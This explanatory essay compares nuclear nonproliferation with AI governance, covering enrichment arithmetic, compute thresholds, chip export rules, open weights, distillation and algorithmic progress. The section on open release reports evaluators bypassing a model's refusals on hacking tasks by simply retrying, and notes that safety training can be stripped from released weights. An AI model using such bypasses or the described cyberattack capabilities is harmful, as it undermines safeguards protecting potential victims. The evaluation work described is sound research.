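# Technical differences between AI and nuclear weapons: chokepoints, compute thresholds and algorithmic progress

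## Why fissile material can be controlled, and how far AI chips resemble it

Nuclear arms control works largely by controlling a material. Building a nuclear weapon requires highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, together called fissile material, and most of the inspections and export rules that states have agreed on since the 1950s serve to establish who holds how much of it. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would apply the same method, controlling advanced computer chips in place of fissile material and limiting the computation that goes into an AI model in place of enrichment. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the nuclear precedent, several of which treat the supply chain for advanced chips as the counterpart of fissile material.

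The comparison depends on the concept of a chokepoint, meaning an input that a dangerous product requires and that a few parties can count, monitor and withhold. Fissile material fits that description about as well as anything does. AI chips fit some parts of it better than uranium does and other parts much worse.

### What a bomb cannot do without

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of the same element that differ in mass. About 99.3 percent of it is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction on its own, and nearly all the rest is uranium-235, which can. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on uranium with up to about 5 percent uranium-235, while weapon designers prefer more than 90 percent. Weapons can also use plutonium, which occurs in nature only in traces. Reactors produce it when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and a reprocessing plant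 then has to separate it from the spent fuel.

The difficulty of enriching uranium, rather than a shortage of ore, keeps bombs rare. Under its standard agreements, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, does not even apply safeguards to uranium still in mining or ore processing. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to exploit the tiny difference in their mass. Plants now do this by spinning uranium gas in long chains of centrifuges at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* treats enrichment as the main obstacle to making weapon-usable uranium.

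Once fissile material exists, it is unusually easy to police. It is radioactive, and a few particles in an environmental sample can reveal enrichment that a state never declared. Nobody can copy it, and a kilogram stays in existence until a reactor or an explosion consumes it, so inspectors can keep accounts and ask where any missing material went.

The unit for these accounts is the "significant quantity", which the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines as the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235), it is 25 kilograms of the uranium-235 contained. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) warns against reading these figures as the minimum for a bomb. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions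 about the adversary, uses 4 kilograms of plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is chronically short of money. Even nuclear control therefore relies on a threshold that somebody had to choose, but the IAEA still plans its inspections around uranium figures that date from 1980.

### The work it takes to enrich one bomb's worth

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which express the effort of sorting uranium from one concentration to another. The method goes back to the physicist Paul Dirac, who in 1941, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory*, gave each batch of uranium a "value" closely related to entropy. The value of a batch is its mass times a function of x, the share of uranium-235 in it:

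V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

The separative work is the value of what comes out of the plant minus the value of what went in. Take one kilogram of product at 90 percent, starting from natural uranium at 0.711 percent and leaving waste (the "tails") at 0.3 percent. No uranium-235 may go missing along the way, so the plant needs (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218.2 kilograms of feed, and it leaves 217.2 kilograms of tails. The function gives 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. Hence:

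1 × 1.758 + 217.2 × 5.771 − 218.2 × 4.869 ≈ 193 SWU

A significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount in 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Producing it takes about 5,360 separative work units (SWU) and six tonnes of natural uranium.

No engineer can reduce the 193 SWU required for this feed, product and tails. A plant can do less separative work by discarding richer tails, but the formula dictates how much more ore it then needs. The formula also means that most of the work comes early, which complicates control. In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), the physicist John Holdren calculates that uranium enriched to 5 percent for a power reactor already contains 71 percent of the separative work needed to reach 93 percent. Before the American strikes of June 2025, Iran had 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Holdren estimates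 that about 1,500 more SWU would have turned it into enough material for 11 to 14 weapons. Iran's plants could do 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year at the time.

Engineers have lowered the price of each separative work unit (SWU). An MIT course note gives the cost of an enrichment task as the cost per SWU times the number of SWU, and centrifuges reduce only the cost per SWU. On Holdren's figures, a modern commercial centrifuge delivers 50 SWU a year and uses 100 to 150 kilowatt-hours for each. Producing a significant quantity per year therefore takes a little over a hundred such machines, with an average draw of 60 to 90 kilowatts and an annual electricity bill below $100,000. A building that uses so little power does not stand out. Older centrifuges do far less, and Iran's first generation managed only about 1 SWU a year, but enrichment has become cheaper and easier to hide as the machines have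 improved.

### Compute as the counterpart

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run an AI model. During training, chips process large amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Researchers count this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Outside researchers estimate it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model. Two examples, both of which have critics, are the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the European Union's AI Act and the 10^26 FLOP threshold in a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

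*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for basing policy on compute. It contrasts chips, which are physical objects, with data, algorithms and finished models, which are information that people can easily copy and share. From this difference it derives four properties that make compute governable.

Compute is detectable, because training at the frontier takes tens of thousands of chips in one place. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. That is several hundred times the figure calculated above for a centrifuge hall, so based on electricity use alone, AI is easier to find. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot have the same computing power at the same time. It is quantifiable,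 because officials can count chips and look up their speed.

That last property makes FLOP somewhat like separative work, because both can be converted into a number of machines running for a length of time. Sastry and colleagues assume that an H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second at its peak and achieves 30 percent of that in practice. On those assumptions, the 20,000-chip cluster needs about 39 days to train a model of GPT-4's size and a little over six months to perform 10^26 FLOP. An inspector who knows the cluster can therefore roughly estimate what its owner can train. FLOP differs from separative work in that physics does not fix how much a given capability requires, and better algorithms keep lowering the amount.

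The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain, and the one for advanced chips is more concentrated than the one for uranium. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre chip designs. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods listed by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which states coordinate nuclear export rules, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. AI chips for data centres also made up under 1 percent of high-end chips produced in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so a regulator could control them without restricting most of the chip industry.

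Sastry and colleagues describe several ways the comparison fails. Chips are not radioactive, which makes them harder to detect at a border. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what it is computing, and most large data centres do ordinary work. They also compare a chip to a centrifuge rather than to uranium, because the chip is the machine that does the processing. Nuclear safeguards track the material that a bomb must contain, so if a state diverts some of it to a weapon, inspectors can find that it is missing. Chip controls cover only the machines that produce a model, and the finished model can be sent over a network while every chip stays where inspectors counted it.

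### Whether chips really constrain anyone

Horowitz and Kahn (2025) reject the comparison outright in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. They argue that AI has no counterpart to plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved advanced Nvidia chips to China on a large scale. The lead held by a few firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States is temporary, and expertise only slightly behind the best is already spreading.

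Part of this objection rests on a doubtful account of nuclear weapons. Horowitz and Kahn contrast copyable knowledge with "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials", but six tonnes of natural uranium is not much, and what is scarce is the capacity to enrich it. That capacity is industrial, like the capacity to make AI chips, and more countries have it. The objection is stronger when it is about substitutes. Nobody can build a bomb without fissile material, but a developer without the best chips can still, with some difficulty, use a larger number of worse ones, wait longer, or find a more efficient method.

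Chips are smuggled, but a small leak matters less for chips than for fissile material. One significant quantity of fissile material that slips past the IAEA may be enough for a weapon, while a few hundred smuggled chips are too few to train a frontier model, which takes tens of thousands working together. More leakage is therefore acceptable for chips than for plutonium. However, training does not use chips up, so smuggled chips accumulate.

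By 2026 the larger leak was legal, or arguably so. Instead of importing chips, Chinese companies could use them through foreign subsidiaries or rent them in foreign data centres. In May the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) restated that exporters need a licence when the buyer has its headquarters in China, wherever the chips are going. Quartz (2026) reported that the guidance responded to the question of whether Chinese firms had obtained Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia. In November the bureau announced a new rule on renting, which it said was meant to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions through remote access in third countries (BIS, 2026).

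*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) summarises the rule. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. That is roughly 760 H100s, which at 30 percent utilisation would perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, somewhat below the European threshold of 10^25. Linked data centres count as one. The rule also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion.

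Early reports suggest that a rule like this would slow Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, one of the leading Chinese developers, usually leaves six months between major releases but expects to need 12 months or more if it loses its overseas computing access entirely. This is a forecast from anonymous sources about a complete cut-off that has not happened. Still, it suggests that Chinese chips and clever methods cannot yet fill the gap. It also suggests that chips are a weaker constraint than plutonium, because Moonshot would still finish its model after a delay, while a state without fissile material cannot build a bomb.

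Horowitz and Kahn write that export controls give the controlling country a window of time before others catch up. The evidence as of 2026 doesn't settle how long that window is. Lithography machines like ASML's took decades and billions of dollars to develop, which suggests a long one. But Sastry and colleagues warn that denying chips to China gives it more reason to build a supply chain without American parts, and Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs, could undercut the curbs. A concentrated supply chain lets a few governments withhold chips, but they must also remain willing to do so year after year, against the interests of the companies that sell them. Baker McKenzie records that in January 2026 the United States relaxed its policy on selling China chips such as the Nvidia H200,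 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

### Why so few states have the bomb

Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, disputes the premise of all this, that withholding fissile material is what stopped the spread of nuclear weapons. He argues in the magazine Asterisk that only nine countries have the bomb mainly because the great majority weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against it. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. People who made such forecasts assumed that the barriers were technical and that any country able to build a bomb would do so. The barriers turned out to be lower than expected, and Pakistan and North Korea overcame them. Sweden, Canada and Australia seriously considered building the bomb but chose not to. South Africa built six warheads and dismantled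 them.

Robichaud credits security guarantees to allies, international controls, the threat of sanctions or force, and a norm against acquiring nuclear weapons with limiting their spread. The international controls, which include control of fissile material, were weak for a long time. He compares the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty in its early years to a white picket fence. He thinks a careful cheater with enough patience would probably succeed even now.

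Scarce fissile material still mattered. It accounted for much of the difficulty of getting a bomb, which states weighed when they decided against one, and it made cheating slow enough for others to notice and respond. Robichaud himself calls enriched uranium and plutonium the limiting factor for weapons, and thinks computing resources are most likely the limiting factor for AI. But if he is right about the record, controls on material worked on states that mostly did not badly want nuclear weapons. Most members of the treaty see little military or political use in them. Advanced AI has large potential civilian benefits for nearly everyone, so chip controls would have to hold back many more governments that do want the technology, with less help from their own restraint.

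## Copying and dual use: what cannot be controlled once a model is trained

Controls on chips have to take effect before training ends. Training produces a file containing the model's weights. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent abroad over a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. Some newer models are larger. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights), according to the investor Tunguz, and would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter.

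### Many chips to train, a few to run

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of advanced AI. He estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI work), while running it, which is called inference, takes only a few. With H100-generation chips, that means about 13, since the model needs a terabyte of memory and each chip has 80 gigabytes. The new American rule on rented compute starts at roughly 760 H100s, so a data centre just under that limit could run more than 50 copies of the model.

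This difference makes training the last practical point of control. Barnett describes a regime that bans training runs above a compute threshold, monitors large clusters and lets people keep using existing models. He calls a model dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe or help build a successor that could, either as trained or after modification. If a developer still trained such a model, monitors would have to watch every cluster able to run it, including very small ones. At each cluster, they would need to detect forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons, or confirm that the chips run only approved models.

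Deleting the model would not solve the monitors' problem. During ordinary training, developers spread many copies of the weights across different chips and regularly save snapshots. Tamper-proof logs would help, but somebody could still extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware, and the developer is in the best position to do it. A government that had deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A company with good security may keep its weights from outsiders for years, but a treaty also has to give assurance that the owner has not kept a copy.

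Uranium is easier to account for than a trained model. When South Africa dismantled its six warheads, inspectors could still weigh the uranium from them. A hidden stock can be no larger than what plants have produced, and the missing uranium may show up in the accounts, though inspectors can't prove that a state has no hidden stock. Copying a model leaves nothing missing, and one hidden copy is as useful as a thousand because it can be copied again.

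Nuclear secrets have leaked too. The smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold Libya a warhead design, but control of fissile material held, and Libya never had the material to use the design. Anyone who obtains a warhead design still has to do all the enrichment. Model weights are closer to the finished product, because whoever obtains them gets the benefit of all the compute that went into training.

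### Open release

Many developers publish their weights deliberately. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute, a developer that does this can no longer monitor use, ban users, repair safeguards on copies already downloaded, or withdraw the model. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but anyone with the weights can often undo this training easily. In the institute's hacking tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

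How quickly a frontier capability becomes available this way depends on the gap between open and closed models, which researchers usually measure in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on an index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

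Other measurements give longer gaps, particularly for hacking. *Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026. Epoch AI had found an average gap of four months in general capability in May. AISI's hacking tests gave four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide to real ability, because developers can tune a model to a test they have seen. Raschka notes that closed companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release.

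Even ten months is short by nuclear standards. The Soviet Union took four years to match the first American bomb, even with help from spies. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare, which is reasonable for patching software. But the gap is a weak substitute for control, because a limit on the leading companies would delay a capability only by months unless it also bound the developers who publish their weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) records that the United States debated a ban on open weights that year and decided against it. An American ban would not have stopped Chinese developers, who make the best open models, from publishing theirs.

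Defenders of chip controls can correctly answer that weights do nothing without hardware, and that large-scale use takes a lot of it. The need for hardware limits some dangers more than others. A developer who wanted to run thousands of AI researchers at once would need a large cluster, which inspectors could find. Barnett concedes that a model that is dangerous only when it can "think" for a very long time may need clusters that are already monitored.

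A single attacker needs far less. AISI ran models through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A long attempt cost an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Neither model can yet break in reliably. GLM-5.2 stalled on average at about step 11, even though the simulated network had no active defenders. By October, however, Epoch AI had used the newer GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on copies that had not yet been updated, for roughly $1,000 each. Scarce chips would limit how many such attacks people could run at once but would not prevent a single attack.

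### Distillation

A model's abilities can also spread without its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. The developer needs only an account with the company that sells access to the stronger model. By contrast, a country that buys electricity from a neighbour's reactor gets no closer to enriching uranium.

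In September 2026 the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, issued an advisory with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accusing Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. CyberScoop reports that it names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and says the campaigns "form the core" of the companies' strategy. The advisory also lists which American models each firm targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web. Anthropic had made a similar accusation in February. Its figures for three of the firms, reported by Just Security, were more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. TechRadar reports that the Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied earlier American accusations of this kind.

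Distillation is widespread, but it is less clear how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from it. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using the output of American models to train Chinese rivals. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

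The quantities suggest that distillation is only part of the explanation. If each of the 16 million exchanges yielded a thousand tokens (pieces of words), the total would be 16 billion, while developers train large models on trillions. Distilled answers can be worth much more per token than ordinary text, because they teach skills that the original developer spent a great deal to produce. But the model that learns from them must still be trained on a great many chips. Moonshot also expects that losing its foreign computing access would at least double the time between its major releases, which suggests that distillation has not replaced compute.

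Distillation is easier to restrict than copying, because every request passes through the original developer's servers. The developer can close suspicious accounts, and outsiders cannot distil a model that the developer uses only internally. But a company that sells access to its best model cannot prevent distillation entirely, and once a distilled model is released with open weights, anyone can copy and run it without using the original developer's servers.

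### The line between power and weapons

If a dangerous model cannot be recalled, inspectors might try to permit harmless models and stop harmful ones, roughly as nuclear inspectors permit power stations. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) describes how the IAEA inspects civil reactors to make sure their material does not go to military programmes. The agency therefore supervises a dual-use industry without banning it, and AI's dual-use nature does not by itself rule out doing the same.

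Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that peaceful AI cannot be separated from harmful AI in the way that nuclear power can be separated from nuclear weapons. A power station can run without anybody enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing spent fuel. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, under which its partners receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium. By contrast, an AI system that helps a chemist find a drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and one that writes a company's mass emails could also write disinformation. The overlap is even closer in computer security, because finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it.

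Peaceful and military nuclear technology overlap more than Klyman and Piliero suggest. They treat enrichment to bomb grade and reprocessing as having no peaceful purpose, but France reprocesses fuel for its power stations, and the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can keep enriching it to weapon grade. Enriching uranium to 5 percent takes most of the work needed to get there. Inspectors can still take a sample, measure the share of uranium-235 and compare it with what the state declared. Fuel at 5 percent cannot explode in a bomb, however its owner uses it. Evaluators can measure a model's skill at hacking too, as AISI does, but that skill is as useful to defenders as to attackers, so a high score doesn't show what the owner will do with the model.

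### Why states let inspectors into reactors

In a 2023 article in *International Organization*, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explained why some dual-use technologies are easier to control than others. They use two measures. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When uses are hard to distinguish, inspectors have to look closely to verify an agreement. When a technology is widely integrated, close inspection exposes military and commercial secrets unrelated to the agreement.

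The study covers 24 armament technologies, some in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases. Five were both hard to distinguish and widely integrated: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Arms control failed in all of these except biotechnology, where the Biological Weapons Convention has serious problems with verification.

Missile limits became easier to agree once military and civilian rockets were easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles and wanted to inspect launch sites, since the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and facilities as the missile force. The Soviets refused and the talks failed. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had become larger and still flew from well-known sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections,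 and the two sides agreed limits on long-range missiles. Military and civilian uses of satellites, by contrast, became harder to separate. A spacecraft able to dock with a satellite and repair it could also sabotage it, and by the 1980s armies and businesses both depended on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

Vaynman and Volpe, unlike Klyman and Piliero, argue that military and civilian nuclear technology are hard to tell apart. They think nuclear technology can still be controlled because it is niche, so an inspector in an enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks or its other industries. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they raised no security risk beyond the civil nuclear programme, and they saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they were not building a bomb. Vaynman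 and Volpe expect military AI to look like civilian AI too, but they expect AI, unlike nuclear technology, to spread through both realms. They conclude that states would do better to agree on behaviour than on capabilities.

Their evidence bears less directly on compute limits. Their data exclude the means of production and components such as microprocessors, so none of the 29 cases resembles a treaty on chips or training runs. A treaty that limited every large run, whatever its purpose, would not need to separate military from civilian models. This would avoid the problem of detection, but it would also stop models meant for medicine or business, whereas nuclear safeguards leave the power industry in operation. The problem of disclosure would remain, because inspectors would enter data centres that also do a lot of other work.

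### Value that rises by degrees

Horowitz and Kahn argue in AI Frontiers that a state either has a nuclear weapon or it doesn't, and that even a crude first one changes its position at once. They compare AI to engines or electricity, whose value depends on how well they perform. Nuclear inspectors are therefore trying to prevent a single event, a state getting its first weapon, and the significant quantity is an estimate of how much material that would take. There is no obvious equivalent amount to write into rules for AI.

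Because an AI model's value rises gradually with its capability, some leaks are more tolerable: a state that gets a slightly better model does not overturn the balance of power. For the same reason, the second-best model is still worth having. Horowitz and Kahn observe that controlling frontier models does little to limit most business, criminal and core military uses if open models close behind the frontier are good enough for them.

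They allow one possible exception, which they consider unproven: superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, and so have the all-or-nothing effect of a first bomb. Barnett's proposals are mostly about this kind of case, in which a model is so dangerous that even one release would be unacceptable. Delaying the spread of each new capability by a few months has some value every time if AI's dangers all grow gradually, but if a single model is that dangerous, a delay after training is worth little unless defenders can use the time to remove the danger.

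## How algorithmic progress lowers the compute a capability needs

A limit on training compute can stop a dangerous model only while that model needs more compute than the limit allows. The amount needed keeps falling because researchers find better network designs, training procedures and data, which let developers match last year's models with less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress.

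### A requirement that shrinks every year

The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed for the same performance. If a new method does with 10^24 FLOP what the old one did with 10^25, its compute-equivalent gain is 10. Suppose that all improvements together produce a gain of g every year. A capability that needs C0 FLOP today will then need, after t years:

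C(t) = C0 / g^t

If algorithmic progress divides the compute a capability needs by g each year, a capability that needs 10^25 FLOP today, the level of the European threshold, will need only 10^23 FLOP after ln(100) / ln(g) years. That is 4.2 years if g is 3, two years if g is 10, and 1.1 years if g is 60. A government that left its threshold at 10^25 FLOP would then miss developers who reached the same capability with a hundredth of the compute.

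Uranium enrichment has no equivalent of algorithmic progress, because physics fixes the separative work needed for a given feed, product and tails. If that requirement also fell threefold each year, the 5,360 separative work units (SWU) needed for one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium would drop to about 54 in a little over four years. One modern centrifuge can do roughly that much work in a year.

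### How fast the requirement falls

The best-known estimate of g, about 3, comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. The estimate covers pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, but not post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and reason through problems.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimated a much higher rate for 2023 to 2025. He combined estimates of training compute with scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score level, he fitted a line to the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and used the slope to measure how fast the required compute fell. The weighted average of the slopes was 57× a year, which he rounds to 60×, and the median was 16×.

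The individual slopes range from 2× to about 30,000× a year, and some rest on only two models, so the median is probably more reliable. One reader objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had set the starting points too high. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44× but the median stayed at 16×. His overall estimate is 20×, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 200×. A comparison of two Chinese models supports a high estimate. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute.

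Scher measures how quickly developers catch up with a capability that somebody has already reached. Catching up is easier than going first, partly because later developers can distil the earlier model. A successful treaty would prevent anyone from training the first dangerous model, so there would be nothing to distil. The rate of progress at the frontier is therefore more relevant for capabilities that no model yet has.

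Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast algorithmic progress lowers the compute a capability needs by merging 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. They assumed that a model's score equals k · log(compute) + b, where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, each trained with one recipe. They then tracked how b rose among the most capable models, excluding distilled ones. They estimated a reduction of about 6× a year, with a range of 1× to 50×. Using Llama 2 alone gives 4× and using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×, a difference they could not explain.

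Anson Ho, who led both the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess is that the compute a capability needs falls about 10× a year when post-training improvements are included, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 50×. A hundredfold fall would take 6.6 years at 2× a year and 14 months at 50×.

These estimates differ partly because there is little data. Companies often do not disclose their training compute, and models soon max out the benchmarks researchers would need for long-term comparisons. The estimates also depend on statistical assumptions. Ho concedes that his 2024 model assumed all developers had equally good methods at any one time, and that correcting this could make the estimated rate of progress up to nine times slower.

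The estimates of algorithmic progress also include gains from better data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a rate of 10× a year implies a millionfold gain in efficiency between them. Ho does not think their designs differ enough to explain a gain that large, and he attributes much of the progress to filtered and synthetic training text and to distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute.

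Scher's benchmark scores reflect the benefits of post-training, but his compute figures mostly leave out the compute that post-training uses, which he considers small for most of his models. Recent models also reason for longer before answering, so the extra compute needed each time someone uses them offsets some of the apparent saving in training compute.

### Gains that appear only in large runs

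Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the sources of the 22,000× total gain that the 2024 estimate implies between 2012 and 2023. They measured the gains from individual well-known improvements made in that period.

They began with ablations, experiments that remove one component to see how much it contributes. They replaced single parts of a small Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with older versions and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a fixed score. Most of the newer parts cut the compute needed by less than 2×. All the tested improvements together, including the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to Transformers, cut it by 7.9×. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7×, so the improvements partly overlap.

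Other studies suggest gains of about 2× from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, up to 3× from better datasets, and 1.6× from better ways of splitting text into tokens. These bring the total to about 76×, still 290 times too small.

Most of the missing gain seems to depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and compared how fast each improved with more compute. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest score, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The gain from switching to Transformers therefore grows with the size of the run. Undoing the main changes to Transformers since 2017 made almost no difference to how fast they improved with scale.

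They identified one other scale-dependent gain. Around 2022 developers learned that they had been making their networks too large and training them on too little data, a mistake that wastes a larger share of compute in larger runs. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the study's figure for 2023 budgets, the efficiency gains were 3.7× from correcting this mistake and 352× from switching to Transformers. Smaller improvements bring the total to 3,360×, within a factor of 6.5 of the earlier estimate. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of that total on a logarithmic scale. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the decade's algorithmic improvements may have yielded only a 20× gain, less than the gain from better hardware.

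If this is right, using a single g for every scale is too simple, and much of what looked like a steady flow of new ideas was one idea yielding larger gains as compute budgets grew by about 4× a year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that the apparent gains would have been much smaller without that growth. A treaty that limited compute would then also slow some of the algorithmic progress that threatens to undermine it. Researchers without access to large training runs might not notice which ideas would work well in them.

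Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the baseline. As budgets grow, the advantage of a mixture-of-experts Transformer over an LSTM rises by about 63 percent a year, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2×. Anyone trying to evade a treaty would already be using Transformers, so only improvements on current methods would weaken the treaty's compute limit.

The weak point is the extrapolation from LSTM runs of less than 10^17 FLOP to runs about five orders of magnitude larger. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that LSTMs might do better with more tuning. When they made the difference in scaling 25 percent larger or smaller, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain, but this does not establish that the trend continues at sizes they didn't test.

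Scher's results are also hard to explain this way. Nearly all the models he compared were already Transformers, yet the compute needed for a given score still fell roughly tenfold or more each year. Better data, distillation and post-training are more likely causes, and Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on them. A cap on compute would probably slow one source of progress, but perhaps not the most important one since 2023.

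### The head start of the largest developers

Compute thresholds can still be useful even as algorithmic progress weakens them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The "access effect" is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" is that the same budget buys a better model, which helps the largest developers too. These developers therefore tend to reach each new capability first, and smaller developers follow as the cost falls.

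The length of the head start depends on g, the factor by which algorithmic progress cuts the compute a capability needs each year. If budgets stay constant and everyone has the same methods, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches a capability 2.1 years later when g is 3, one year later when g is 10, and less than seven months later when g is 60. But the largest developers have increased their spending faster than others and have stopped publishing many of their methods, which lengthens their lead.

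Pilz and colleagues want governments to use this time by requiring large developers to test new models for dangerous capabilities and share what they find, so that others can build defences before the capabilities spread. A compute threshold for this purpose only has to cover the largest current training runs, so it doesn't matter much that developers can now reach last year's capabilities with less compute than the threshold.

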